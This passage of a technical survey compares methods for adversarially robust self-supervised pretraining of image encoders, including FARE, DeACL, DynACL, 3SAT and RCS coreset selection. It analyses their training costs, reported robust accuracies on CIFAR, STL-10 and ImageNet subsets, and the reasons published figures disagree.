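$T$ is the original CLIP encoder and $S$ is the copy being trained. This direct match gave DeACL higher clean accuracy but less robustness. FARE uses squared distance because the outputs of LLaVA and similar models depend on the length of a feature vector, which cosine similarity ignores. FARE trains for two epochs on ImageNet images without labels, although CLIP was originally trained with captions.

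The table compares FARE with TeCoA, a method that uses ImageNet's labels to make CLIP more robust. Both were trained with perturbations of up to 4/255. The zero-shot columns show averages over 13 datasets, and the evaluation uses two gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack.

| Encoder | Zero-shot clean | Zero-shot robust, 4/255 | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 74.9 | 0.0 |
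| TeCoA | 54.2 | 31.9 | 75.2 | 44.3 |
| FARE | 61.1 | 32.4 | 70.4 | 33.3 |

Labels help on ImageNet, where TeCoA is 11 points more robust than FARE. On the other datasets, FARE is just as robust and has almost seven points more clean accuracy, because it does not reshape the features around one set of classes. Its zero-shot accuracy is still 12 points lower than the original CLIP's.

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, trace part of this loss to the early stages of fine-tuning, when clean accuracy drops sharply, especially with large perturbations. Their method keeps FARE's loss but limits how far the clean features may move:

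$$\|S(x)-T(x)\|_2^2\le\rho\,\|T(x)\|_2^2 .$$

A small auxiliary network sets the strength of this constraint for each image and raises it when the features drift too far. With $\rho=0.1$, clean accuracy stayed stable even when training used perturbations of 10/255. Across values of $\rho$, LORE gave better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than adding a fixed penalty to FARE. The constraint also guarantees that an image's cosine similarity to any text changes by at most $2\sqrt{\rho}$. At $\rho=0.1$ this bound is 0.63, too loose to guarantee that the predicted class stays the same, so the evidence for LORE is its measured accuracy.

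Later work also matches an original encoder's features to defend against other kinds of attack. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) does this to protect the visual encoder of robot-control models against adversarial patches, which change one region of the image. Its loss trains the encoder to match the original features on both clean and patched images, and the rest of the robot model needs no retraining.

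FARE had the highest clean accuracy when *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) compared several ways of making a smaller CLIP model robust. The full version of the paper's own method, which trains on web images with their captions, averaged 38.39% robust and 55.84% clean accuracy. The robustness tests used a perturbation limit of 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

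## What pretraining costs

DeACL saves a great deal of computation by attacking images only in its second stage, because attacks take more computation than any other part of robust pretraining. Each PGD step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the pixels. A $K$-step attack therefore requires $K$ forward and $K$ backward passes for each perturbed image before the algorithm updates any weights.

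### Counting passes through the network

Fang and colleagues compare 3SAT with DynACL by counting these passes, treating a forward and a backward pass as equally expensive. For each image, both methods make four forward passes with the views they train on. DynACL also attacks two views and 3SAT attacks one, which gives

$$\text{DynACL: } 4+4K, \qquad \text{3SAT: } 4+2K .$$

Both methods use five attack steps, so the totals are 24 and 14, a ratio of 0.58. The measured training times were 29.4 and 14.28 hours, a ratio of 0.49. Fang and colleagues consider the two ratios consistent, but their formulas cannot give a ratio below one half for any $K$.

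The count also omits the backward pass that updates the weights, but including it would not explain the difference. If the update takes four backward passes in DynACL and two in 3SAT, the totals become 28 and 16, and the ratio is still 0.57. Some of 3SAT's advantage must come from elsewhere, perhaps from its training code, which builds on the solo-learn library.

In *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 with ACL on CIFAR-10, using one RTX A5000 GPU. Training took 42.8 hours with the usual five-step attack and 21.7 hours with a one-step attack (FGSM). The four extra steps therefore took about 21 hours, or 5.3 hours each. At that rate, the five-step attack accounts for about 62% of the total time, and weight updates, augmentation and other work account for the rest.

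The one-step attack halved the time but left the encoder with no robustness. Under SLF, its accuracy was 86.70% on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. DynACL with a one-step attack scored 1.02%. Two steps can be enough when a frozen teacher supplies fixed targets, as in ProFeAT.

3SAT could also save time by lengthening its warm-up, when it trains without attacks and needs only two of its four forward passes. By Fang and colleagues' method of counting, the default 200-epoch warm-up on CIFAR-100 gives an average of 11.6 passes per image. An 800-epoch warm-up would reduce that average to 4.4, and it lowered robust accuracy by less than a point.

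### Measured training times

The table gives published training times in hours for a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 wherever the dataset is clear. The label-free methods ran for 1,000 epochs, but DeACL added about 100 epochs of adversarial training to its 1,000 epochs of SimCLR. Supervised adversarial training ran for 120 epochs on the A5000 and 200 in the AdvCL paper. The hardware differs between columns, so only times in the same column can be compared.

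| Method | One RTX 3090 | One RTX A5000 | AdvCL paper, GPU model not given with the times | DeACL paper, GPU model not given with the times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | – | 5.2 | 3.9 | – |
| RoCL | – | – | 34.2 | 38.2 (two GPUs) |
| ACL | 32.7 | 42.8 | 35.2 | 63.6 (one GPU) |
| AdvCL | 105.0 | 57.8 | 105.0 | 75.6 (four GPUs) |
| DynACL | 29.4 | 42.9 | – | – |
| 3SAT | 14.28 | – | – | – |
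| DeACL | – | – | – | 10.8 (one GPU) |

The first column comes from Fang and colleagues, but its figures for ACL, AdvCL and DynACL are identical to those Luo and colleagues published two years earlier, so Fang and colleagues probably measured only 3SAT. The AdvCL figure may be even older. Fan and colleagues report 377.89 seconds per epoch for AdvCL, which comes to 105.0 hours over 1,000 epochs. If Luo and colleagues took their figure from there, it may not have been measured on an RTX 3090.

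It is uncertain how much longer AdvCL takes than ACL. It took about three times as long in Fan and colleagues' tests, but only 1.35 times as long on the A5000. In the DeACL paper, it used 4.8 times as much GPU time. Luo and colleagues attribute the extra time to the high-frequency view and to training on pseudo-labels throughout.

DynACL's schedule adds almost no time to pretraining. Xu and colleagues left out DynACL's stop-gradient operation, and their times for DynACL and ACL differ by only 0.1 hours. Luo and colleagues included the operation and found DynACL 10% faster than ACL, because it avoids computing gradients for one of the two views.

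ACL takes longer than supervised adversarial training mostly because it runs for more epochs. In Fan and colleagues' tests, an ACL epoch took 126.8 seconds and a supervised epoch 69.55 seconds, a factor of 1.8. ACL also ran for five times as many epochs, so it took about nine times as long overall. AP-DPE, the ensemble version of the earlier pretext-task approach, took almost two hours per epoch, or 291 hours for 150 epochs.

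Kim and colleagues report that pretraining with RoCL for 1,000 epochs took about 41.7 hours on two RTX 2080 GPUs. They consider clean accuracy and robustness high enough after 500 epochs, and stopping there would halve the time.

Zhang and colleagues explain DeACL's speed with a calculation. Suppose label-free training needs $M$ times as many epochs as supervised training, and attacks make each epoch $N$ times slower. A method that combines label-free training with attacks then takes $M\times N$ times as long as ordinary supervised training. DeACL does one after the other, which takes only $M+N$ times as long. With their example values of $M=10$ and $N=7$, the factors are 70 and 17.

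DeACL's reported training time is 0.45 days, or 10.8 hours, with no breakdown by stage. Counting passes gives a rough split. SimCLR, the first stage, needs two forward and two backward passes per image, or 4,000 over 1,000 epochs. The second stage needs about 15 passes per image, including ten for the attack, or 1,500 over 100 epochs. The second stage therefore accounts for about 27% of the work, so a practitioner who already has a suitable encoder would need roughly three hours.

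The same count suggests that the 10.8 hours include both stages. ACL needs about 28,000 passes per image over 1,000 epochs, 5.1 times as many as both stages of DeACL together and 19 times as many as the second stage alone. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ACL took 5.9 times as long as DeACL, which is much closer to the ratio for both stages. Fang and colleagues report that 3SAT was the fastest method in their comparison, but they did not include DeACL.

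### Choosing a smaller training set without labels

Xu and colleagues, who also developed AIR, reduce training time by using fewer images. Their method, robustness-aware coreset selection (RCS), looks for a coreset, a small subset of the training set that can stand in for the whole. Earlier methods for choosing such subsets relied on class labels. RCS instead measures how far an attack can move an image's representation:

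$$\ell_{\mathrm{RD}}(x;\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} d\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,h_\theta(x)\big).$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the encoder with its projector, and $d$ is by default the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Xu and colleagues call this quantity the representational divergence. A robust encoder has a low divergence, and computing it takes only an attack and two network outputs. RCS sums the divergence over a small set $U$ of unlabelled validation images.

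The best coreset would be the one that gives the lowest total divergence after training. Finding it directly would mean training a network on every possible subset, so RCS replaces the full training run with a single gradient step:

$$S^{*}=\arg\min_{|S|=k|X|}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RD}}\big(U;\;\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACL}}(S;\theta)\big),$$

where $X$ is the full training set and $k$ the fraction to keep. There are still far too many subsets to try, so a greedy algorithm builds the coreset one batch at a time:

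1. Divide the training images into batches of 512 and compute the gradient $q_m$ of the ACL loss on each batch.
2. Compute the gradient $q_U$ of the divergence on the validation images.
3. Add the batch with the largest dot product $q_U^\top q_m$ to the coreset.
4. Update a temporary copy of the network with that batch's gradient, then return to step 2 until the coreset is full.

A large dot product means that a training step on the batch should also lower the divergence. For example, suppose the network has two weights and $q_U=(2,1)$. Batches with gradients $(1,3)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ score 5, 3 and −1, so the algorithm takes the first. It then recomputes $q_U$ for the updated network but reuses the old batch gradients. The new $q_U$ may change the order of the other two batches. On CIFAR-10, selecting 20% of the images takes about 98 batch gradients and 19 validation gradients.

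Xu and colleagues save more time by computing gradients only for the projector and shortening the attack to three steps during selection. Training begins with 100 epochs on all the images so that the gradients are informative. RCS then chooses a new coreset every 20 epochs.

They also prove a lower limit on the quality of the greedy choice. The proof adds a constant $\sigma$ to the objective for every selected image, which makes greedy selection provably reasonable without changing which subset of a given size is best. With $G$ for the negative of the total divergence, the result is

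$$G(\hat S)\;\ge\; G^{*}-(G^{*}+kN\sigma)\,e^{-1/(2\sigma-1)},$$

where $\hat S$ is the greedy choice, $G^{*}$ the best possible value and $N$ the number of training images. This guarantee is too weak to be useful. The constant $\sigma$ is always greater than 1 and grows with the sizes of the validation set and the coreset. For 10,000 selected images and a best divergence near zero, even $\sigma=1$ would allow the greedy choice's total divergence to be about 3,700 higher than the optimum. The case for RCS therefore depends on its experimental results.

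### How much time coreset selection saves

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs on one RTX A5000 and tested with SLF. The percentage of images applies after the warm-up. Xu and colleagues ran each experiment three times and report the median.

| Pretraining | Images used | Hours | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | All | 42.8 | 78.87 | 39.19 |
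| ACL, random subset | 5% | 6.5 | 67.45 | 22.96 |
| ACL, RCS | 5% | 7.6 | 72.56 | 32.49 |
| ACL, random subset | 20% | 11.8 | 72.01 | 29.87 |
| ACL, RCS | 20% | 13.0 | 75.96 | 37.21 |
| ACL, RCS, 300-epoch warm-up | 20% | 19.6 | 78.18 | 39.01 |
| DynACL | All | 42.9 | 75.39 | 45.05 |
| DynACL, RCS | 20% | 13.1 | 75.16 | 44.32 |
| AdvCL | All | 57.8 | 80.89 | 42.36 |
| AdvCL, RCS | 10% | 13.5 | 77.93 | 38.89 |

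Using RCS to select 20% of the images cuts ACL's training time by 70% and lowers its robust accuracy by about two percentage points. DynACL loses only 0.73 points for a similar time saving. Selecting the images adds little more than an hour. A longer warm-up recovers nearly all of ACL's lost accuracy and still saves more than half the time. The loss is larger on STL-10, where DynACL's robust accuracy fell from 46.51% to 43.27% when RCS reduced its training time from 74.7 to 22.9 hours.

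The losses may be smaller when the encoder moves to another dataset. Xu and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-100, tested on STL-10 with ALF, and ran the four attacks in AutoAttack separately. Under FAB, the most damaging attack, an ACL encoder trained on a 10% coreset scored 25.62%, compared with 24.60% for one trained on all the images. With DynACL, the coreset encoder scored 0.77 points lower than the one trained on all the images.

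In these experiments, RCS beats random selection by more than seven points of robust accuracy at 20%. The gap is surprising because RCS chooses among randomly formed batches of 512 images, which should be very similar to one another. Smaller batches would give it more choice, but batches of 64 raised robust accuracy by only 0.27 points.

One possible explanation is that the random baseline changed its subset less often and so trained on fewer distinct images. Xu and colleagues describe random selection as a direct replacement for the greedy step, which would rule this out, but they took its implementation from an existing library. How often the coreset changes does matter, since RCS reached 38.17% when it chose a new one every ten epochs and 35.54% when it chose one every 50.

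A more useful baseline would be ordinary ACL with fewer epochs. It could train for about 300 epochs on the full training set in the 13 hours that RCS needs with 20% of the images. Xu and colleagues do not report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the saving depends on choosing images well and how much would come from stopping earlier.

### ImageNet-1K at 32 by 32 pixels

Xu and colleagues also used RCS to run ACL on ImageNet-1K, and believe they were the first to do so efficiently. They shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images. At the usual 224 by 224, each image would have had 49 times as many pixels. They trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 for 200 epochs on four RTX A5000s, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a 5% coreset.

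The RCS paper estimates that ACL on all the images would take 650.2 hours, or 27 days, and this run was not attempted. RCS took 111.8 hours. The paper lists a warm-up of 200 epochs, but that would take up the whole run and leave no time for training on the coreset. The 94.3 hours reported for random selection is consistent with a warm-up of 20 epochs.

The table shows how the encoders performed on CIFAR images, with accuracy under AutoAttack before clean accuracy.

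| Pretraining on ImageNet-1K | Hours | CIFAR-10, SLF | CIFAR-10, AFF | CIFAR-100, SLF | CIFAR-100, AFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, no attacks | 147.4 | 0.01 / 84.36 | 49.71 / 86.63 | 0.01 / 57.34 | 25.11 / 61.33 |
| ACL, random 5% | 94.3 | 15.89 / 68.75 | 50.12 / 84.75 | 10.50 / 38.53 | 25.46 / 59.63 |
| ACL, RCS 5% | 111.8 | 22.45 / 70.02 | 52.21 / 85.23 | 14.55 / 40.28 | 28.24 / 60.25 |

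RCS gives better robust accuracy than ordinary contrastive learning in less time. After full fine-tuning, its robust accuracy is 2.50 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 3.13 points higher on CIFAR-100, but its clean accuracy is about one point lower.

With a frozen encoder, however, pretraining on ImageNet does much worse than pretraining on the target dataset. The Wide-ResNet scored 22.45% on CIFAR-10 after 111.8 hours on four GPUs. A smaller ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10, also with RCS, reached 37.21% after 13 hours on one GPU. Separating the effect of the small coreset from that of the change of dataset would require a run on the full ImageNet set.

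## How the reported robust accuracies compare

Two robust accuracies are comparable only if the network, the training images, the fine-tuning and the attack all match. RobustSSL, a public benchmark for robust label-free pretraining, standardises the fine-tuning and the attack. It ranks encoders separately under SLF, ALF and AFF, and always uses the standard version of AutoAttack. It also records clean accuracy and average accuracy on corrupted images at five levels of severity. Researchers can choose the learning rate and batch size for each encoder or let AutoLoRa set them. Using AutoLoRa makes it harder to favour one method by tuning it more carefully.

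The scores in the next three tables come from papers that use the same three protocols. Each cell gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, then clean accuracy. The ACL and DynACL figures come from Xu and colleagues, who fine-tuned both with Luo and colleagues' published code. That code trains the classifier or the whole network for 25 epochs. The AdvCL, DeACL and ProFeAT papers used their own procedures, so a small gap between rows from different papers means little.

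### Frozen encoders

The first table covers SLF, in which the classifier trains on clean images.

| Method | Network | Extra data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | ResNet-18 | None | 26.12 / 77.90 | 8.72 / 42.93 | 26.51 / 78.19 | Luo and colleagues |
| ACL | ResNet-18 | None | 37.39 / 78.27 | 15.78 / 45.70 | 35.80 / 67.90 | Xu and colleagues |
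| AdvCL, own clusters | ResNet-18 | None | 37.46 / 73.23 | 15.45 / 37.58 | 45.26 / 72.11 | Luo and colleagues |
| ACL-AIR | ResNet-18 | None | 38.89 / 80.03 | 16.14 / 49.75 | 36.94 / 68.91 | Xu and colleagues |
| AdvCL | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 42.57 / 80.85 | 19.78 / 48.34 | – | Fan and colleagues |
| DynACL | ResNet-18 | None | 45.05 / 75.39 | 19.31 / 45.67 | 46.49 / 69.59 | Xu and colleagues |
| DynACL-AIR | ResNet-18 | None | 45.17 / 78.08 | 20.45 / 46.84 | 47.66 / 72.30 | Xu and colleagues |
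| DeACL | ResNet-18 | None | 45.31 / 80.17 | 20.34 / 52.79 | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| DynACL++ | ResNet-18 | None | 46.46 / 79.81 | 20.05 / 52.26 | 47.21 / 70.93 | Luo and colleagues |
| DynACL-AIR++ | ResNet-18 | None | 46.99 / 81.80 | 20.61 / 53.93 | 47.90 / 71.44 | Xu and colleagues |
| ProFeAT | ResNet-18 | None | 47.02 / 81.68 | 22.61 / 53.47 | – | Addepalli and colleagues |
| 3SAT | ResNet-18 | None | 49.73 / 89.14 | 28.04 / 57.89 | 48.20 / 83.97 | Fang and colleagues |
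| ProFeAT | Wide-ResNet-34-10 | None | 51.95 / 87.62 | 26.81 / 61.08 | – | Addepalli and colleagues |

Among the ResNet-18s, 3SAT has the highest robust accuracy on all three datasets. Second place on CIFAR-10 is unclear because DynACL++, DynACL-AIR++ and ProFeAT are within 0.56 points of one another, and two BYORL runs with apparently identical settings differed by 0.40 points. DeACL would rank above all three with the 48.15% it reached in Addepalli and colleagues' retest.

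On CIFAR-100, the distilled encoders do better relative to the other methods. ProFeAT leads DynACL-AIR++ by two points, and DeACL, which scored 21.91% in a retest, is also ahead of DynACL-AIR++. On STL-10, all the methods from AdvCL to 3SAT score within three points of each other and about ten points above ACL. RoCL has the second-highest clean accuracy on STL-10 but the lowest robust accuracy, so high clean accuracy does not imply high robust accuracy.

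DynACL-AIR++ combines AIR with the pseudo-label stage of DynACL++. Its robust accuracy is 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than that of DynACL++ on each dataset, and its clean accuracy is up to two points higher. AIR and the pseudo-label stage therefore seem to work together, although each gain is small.

In ALF the classifier trains on adversarial images instead. All the networks in the next table are ResNet-18s.

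| Method | Extra data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | None | 29.69 / 75.62 | – | – | Luo and colleagues |
| AdvCL, own clusters | None | 37.28 / 73.15 | – | – | Luo and colleagues |
| ACL | None | 40.61 / 75.56 | 17.36 / 42.69 | 38.10 / 69.96 | Xu and colleagues |
| ACL-AIR | None | 41.39 / 78.29 | 18.68 / 47.07 | 39.05 / 71.30 | Xu and colleagues |
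| AdvCL | ImageNet | 42.54 / 79.41 | – | – | Luo and colleagues |
| DynACL | None | 45.65 / 72.90 | 20.30 / 43.58 | 47.69 / 67.65 | Xu and colleagues |
| DynACL-AIR | None | 46.01 / 77.42 | 21.23 / 45.63 | 48.89 / 71.60 | Xu and colleagues |
| DynACL++ | None | 47.95 / 78.84 | 22.24 / 49.92 | 48.06 / 69.51 | Xu and colleagues |
| DynACL-AIR++ | None | 48.23 / 79.56 | 22.96 / 52.09 | 48.59 / 71.45 | Xu and colleagues |
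| 3SAT | None | 54.81 / 88.23 | – | – | Fang and colleagues |

Under ALF, the methods rank in almost the same order on CIFAR-10 as under SLF. The gain over SLF ranges from zero for AdvCL to 3.57 points for RoCL and 5.08 for 3SAT. BYORL's ResNet-34 would fall between ACL and ACL-AIR at 41.30%, but that figure was measured with a slightly different set of attacks.

For RoCL, the table gives the 29.69% that Luo and colleagues measured, not the miscopied 8.72% in Fang and colleagues' comparison.

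Training the classifier on adversarial images usually lowers clean accuracy, as it does for every method on CIFAR-10. On STL-10, however, ACL's clean accuracy rises by about two points. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled images, so an ordinary linear classifier may overfit, and the adversarial images may act as regularisation.

### After full fine-tuning

All the networks are ResNet-18s. AFF trains the whole network on labelled adversarial images. Addepalli and colleagues trained the network in the first row from random weights with the TRADES loss, which Luo and colleagues also use for AFF.

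| Starting point | Extra data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | None | 47.60 / 83.74 | 23.14 / 59.07 | – | Addepalli and colleagues |
| RoCL | None | 45.02 / 78.51 | – | – | Luo and colleagues |
| RoCL | None | 47.88 / 81.01 | 22.38 / 55.10 | – | Fan and colleagues |
| AdvCL, own clusters | None | 48.58 / 82.31 | – | – | Luo and colleagues |
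| ACL | None | 49.42 / 82.14 | 24.16 / 56.68 | 43.21 / 72.55 | Xu and colleagues |
| AdvCL | ImageNet | 49.77 / 83.62 | 24.72 / 56.77 | – | Fan and colleagues |
| ACL-AIR | None | 49.84 / 82.42 | 25.27 / 57.79 | 43.75 / 72.84 | Xu and colleagues |
| DynACL++ | None | 50.31 / 81.94 | 25.21 / 57.30 | 41.84 / 72.36 | Xu and colleagues |
| DeACL | None | 50.39 / 83.95 | 25.48 / 59.86 | – | Zhang and colleagues |
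| DynACL | None | 50.52 / 81.86 | 24.70 / 57.22 | 45.64 / 72.14 | Xu and colleagues |
| DynACL-AIR | None | 50.60 / 82.14 | 25.34 / 57.44 | 48.10 / 73.10 | Xu and colleagues |
| DynACL-AIR++ | None | 50.65 / 82.36 | 25.48 / 57.57 | 44.09 / 72.42 | Xu and colleagues |
| 3SAT | None | 66.79 / 93.55 | – | – | Fang and colleagues |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 26.12% for RoCL to 45.17% for DynACL-AIR under SLF, but only from 45.02% to 50.60% under AFF. The AFF gap shrinks from 5.58 points to 2.72 with Fan and colleagues' figure of 47.88% for RoCL.

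Fine-tuning narrows the gap between methods because it helps weak encoders most. It adds 18.90 points to RoCL, 12.03 to ACL, 5.47 to DynACL and 3.85 to DynACL++. The exception is 3SAT, which starts with the most robust frozen encoder and still gains 17.06 points. This large gain is another reason to test its disputed AFF score independently.

AFF narrows the gaps between methods less on STL-10, where fine-tuning has a tenth as many labels. DynACL-AIR leads ACL there by 11.86 points under SLF and by 4.89 under AFF. Even with AIR, the pseudo-label stage lowers robustness on this dataset, leaving DynACL-AIR++ 4.01 points below DynACL-AIR after AFF.

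Compared with training from random weights, ACL adds 1.82 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and DynACL-AIR adds 3.00. Both lose about 1.6 points of clean accuracy, so part of the gain could come from trading clean accuracy for robustness. DeACL improves on the TRADES network in both clean and robust accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, which is better evidence that pretraining helps. All these comparisons use results from different papers. Addepalli and colleagues also fitted a new linear classifier to the TRADES network, which may have made it less robust.

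In one study, Jiang and colleagues found that ACL raised robust accuracy under PGD by 3.46 points. Their baseline, trained from random weights, scored almost the same under PGD as Addepalli and colleagues' TRADES network, so the two baselines are probably about equally strong. Luo and colleagues report 48.96% under AutoAttack for a supervised network after AFF, but that network had apparently already been trained with Mądry's method, so it is not a baseline trained from scratch.

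The benefit largely disappears when pretraining uses images from a different dataset. Xu and colleagues ran AFF on CIFAR-10 with encoders pretrained on CIFAR-100. ACL reached 44.07% and DynACL-AIR 47.92%, compared with 47.60% from random weights. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and finetuned on CIFAR-100, ACL reached 22.67% and DynACL-AIR 24.82%, compared with 23.14% from random weights. The choice of pretraining images mattered most on STL-10, where DynACL-AIR scored 48.10% after pretraining on STL-10's own unlabelled images and 35.66% after pretraining on CIFAR-10.

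*Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* introduces SNORD, a newer method for training with few labels. SNORD improves the pseudo-labels from an initial stage of ordinary training, then limits the harm from incorrect ones during adversarial training. The paper reports robust accuracy up to 22% higher than earlier methods achieved when labels are scarce. SNORD uses some labels from the start, so its scores do not belong in the SLF table, but it is a natural competitor to ACL's few-label procedure, which succeeded largely because its pseudo-labels were accurate.

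### Why figures for one method disagree

Kim and colleagues reported 40.27% robust accuracy for RoCL on CIFAR-10 under SLF, while Luo and colleagues reported 26.12%. Most of this 14-point difference comes from using different attacks. Fan and colleagues tested a single RoCL encoder with both PGD and AutoAttack and found a gap of 11.16 points. The remaining three points must come from differences in training or fine-tuning. Clean accuracy, which is measured without an attack, also fell from 83.71% in the original paper to 79.90% and then 77.90% in the retests.

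Robust accuracy falls much less for other encoders when AutoAttack replaces PGD. Each row of the next table shows one group's results for the same network under both attacks, using SLF on CIFAR-10.

| Encoder | PGD | AutoAttack | Difference | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 39.54 | 28.38 | 11.16 | Fan and colleagues |
| DeACL | 53.95 | 45.31 | 8.64 | Zhang and colleagues |
| AdvCL | 50.45 | 42.57 | 7.88 | Fan and colleagues |
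| DynACL | 48.40 | 45.04 | 3.36 | Luo and colleagues |
| ACL | 40.44 | 37.62 | 2.82 | Luo and colleagues |
| DynACL++ | 49.21 | 46.46 | 2.75 | Luo and colleagues |
| ProFeAT | 49.55 | 47.02 | 2.53 | Addepalli and colleagues |

DeACL appears almost five points more robust than DynACL++ under PGD, and AdvCL appears slightly more robust, but DynACL++ has higher robust accuracy than both under AutoAttack. PGD overstates the robustness of DeACL and AdvCL more than that of DynACL++, so a ranking based on PGD would favour those two methods.

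ACL's reported accuracy is higher under the stronger attack. Jiang and colleagues reported 30.31% under PGD for a frozen encoder with a classifier trained on clean images, and Luo and colleagues later reported 37.62% under AutoAttack. A stronger attack cannot raise a fixed network's accuracy, so something else must have changed between the two evaluations.

The encoder is unlikely to be the cause of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues downloaded Jiang and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 weights and obtained 37.39% under AutoAttack. The original ALF accuracy of 44.22% under PGD also agrees with later results, such as the 45.40% in Fan and colleagues' tests. If the encoder or the test attack had been very different, the ALF scores should have disagreed too. The disagreement appears only when the classifier trains on clean images, which suggests that it comes from how Jiang and colleagues trained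 that classifier. Clean accuracy was about 79% in both papers, but linear classifiers with nearly the same clean accuracy can differ greatly in how much they rely on features that an attacker can change.

Xu and colleagues found that performance after transfer is sensitive to fine-tuning settings such as the learning rate. The table shows how much these settings can matter, using ALF results from their AutoLoRa experiments on STL-10 with encoders pretrained on CIFAR-100.

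| Encoder | Usual settings | AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|
| DynACL | 26.24 / 45.70 | 26.53 / 51.74 |
| DynACL-AIR | 26.60 / 48.55 | 26.89 / 49.02 |

DynACL-AIR has 2.85 points more clean accuracy than DynACL with the usual settings, but 2.72 points less with AutoLoRa. Robust accuracy changes little in this case, though DynACL's rose by 2.21 points when the encoder was pretrained on CIFAR-10. Small differences in clean accuracy after transfer may therefore depend as much on the learning rate as on the pretraining method.

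Reported scores also differ because research groups pretrain encoders separately. Xu and colleagues closely reproduced DynACL's scores using its published weights. For ACL, they had access to published weights only for the CIFAR datasets, so they presumably trained the STL-10 encoder themselves. It scored 35.80%, compared with 33.24% in Luo and colleagues' tests. DynACL's advantage over ACL on STL-10 is therefore about eleven points using the first figure and thirteen using the second.

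### Subsets and reduced versions of ImageNet

There is much less evidence on ImageNet images. In 2023 Xu and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported ACL or DynACL results on high-resolution datasets, so they trained encoders on Imagenette at 256 by 256 pixels. The only comparison on Tiny ImageNet comes from Fan and colleagues, who used PGD.

| Dataset | Method | Network | Attack | Clean | Robust |
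|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | DynACL | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 79.41 | 57.15 |
| Imagenette | DynACL-AIR | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 80.61 | 58.34 |
| Imagenette | DynACL | ResNet-50 | AutoAttack | 80.74 | 58.98 |
| Imagenette | DynACL-AIR | ResNet-50 | AutoAttack | 81.66 | 60.10 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ACL | ResNet-18 | PGD | – | 17.25 |
| Tiny ImageNet | AdvCL | ResNet-18 | PGD | – | 19.39 |

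Accuracies on Imagenette and Tiny ImageNet cannot be compared, because Imagenette has ten classes that are easy to tell apart, while Tiny ImageNet has 200. Guessing would give 10% on Imagenette and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The comparison between networks on Imagenette is also not quite fair, because limited GPU memory forced Xu and colleagues to use batches of 256 images for the ResNet-18 and 128 for the ResNet-50. They expect larger batches to improve the results.

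There is no robust accuracy to put in the table for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Ho and Vasconcelos used CLAE to pretrain on 100 ImageNet classes but measured only clean accuracy. Luo et al. and Fang et al. tested only on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, so 3SAT has no result on any ImageNet subset.

Two larger experiments use all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but the methods that lead on small images still haven't been compared on a common ImageNet benchmark. The coreset version of ACL was trained on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and tested on CIFAR. BYORL reached 45.44% on ImageNet itself, but with a much larger network and half the usual perturbation limit.

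### Supervised reference scores

Whether label-free pretraining matches supervised adversarial training depends heavily on the supervised network chosen for comparison. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank robust classifiers and provide downloadable models. They accept only defences that always give the same output for the same input and generally have usable gradients, which would exclude RoCL's randomised classifier. They also invite attacks designed for particular networks and list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, even when it is below the AutoAttack score.

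The next table gives supervised CIFAR-10 results for networks of about ResNet-18 size. The last network is a PreActResNet-18, which applies normalisation before each convolution instead of after it.

| Supervised training | Clean | AutoAttack | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, then a new linear classifier | 79.77 | 42.22 | Fan and colleagues |
| Mądry's method with tuned settings | 84.35 | 46.23 | Luo and colleagues |
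| TRADES, then a new linear classifier | 83.74 | 47.60 | Addepalli and colleagues |
| Improved augmentation (2022) | 85.71 | 52.48 | Croce and colleagues |
| Generated images (Sehwag and colleagues) | 84.59 | 55.54 | Croce and colleagues |
| Generated images (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) | 87.35 | 58.50 | Croce and colleagues |

A frozen DynACL++ encoder, at 46.46%, beats only the first two of the six networks, and the frozen 3SAT encoder beats the first three. The 2022 network, whose improvement came from augmentation, is probably the fairest comparison for label-free methods that use only CIFAR-10 images. Its robust accuracy is 2.75 points higher than 3SAT's under SLF and nearly two points higher than DynACL-AIR's after full fine-tuning.

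On CIFAR-100, by contrast, 3SAT's 28.04% under SLF is slightly above the 27.67% of a ResNet-18 trained with the same augmentation strategy. The best supervised network of this size in the collection, which used generated images, reached 28.88%. No other frozen ResNet-18 pretrained without labels comes within five points of these scores. 3SAT's CIFAR-100 result therefore needs replication nearly as much as its AFF result on CIFAR-10.

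The collection also weakens the claim that ProFeAT outperforms TRADES on CIFAR-10 with a Wide-ResNet-34-10. ProFeAT's 51.95% narrowly beat Addepalli and colleagues' own TRADES network, but Croce and colleagues list 53.08% for the original TRADES network with the same architecture. The highest score they list for this architecture is 62.83%, from a 2021 network that apparently used extra training images.

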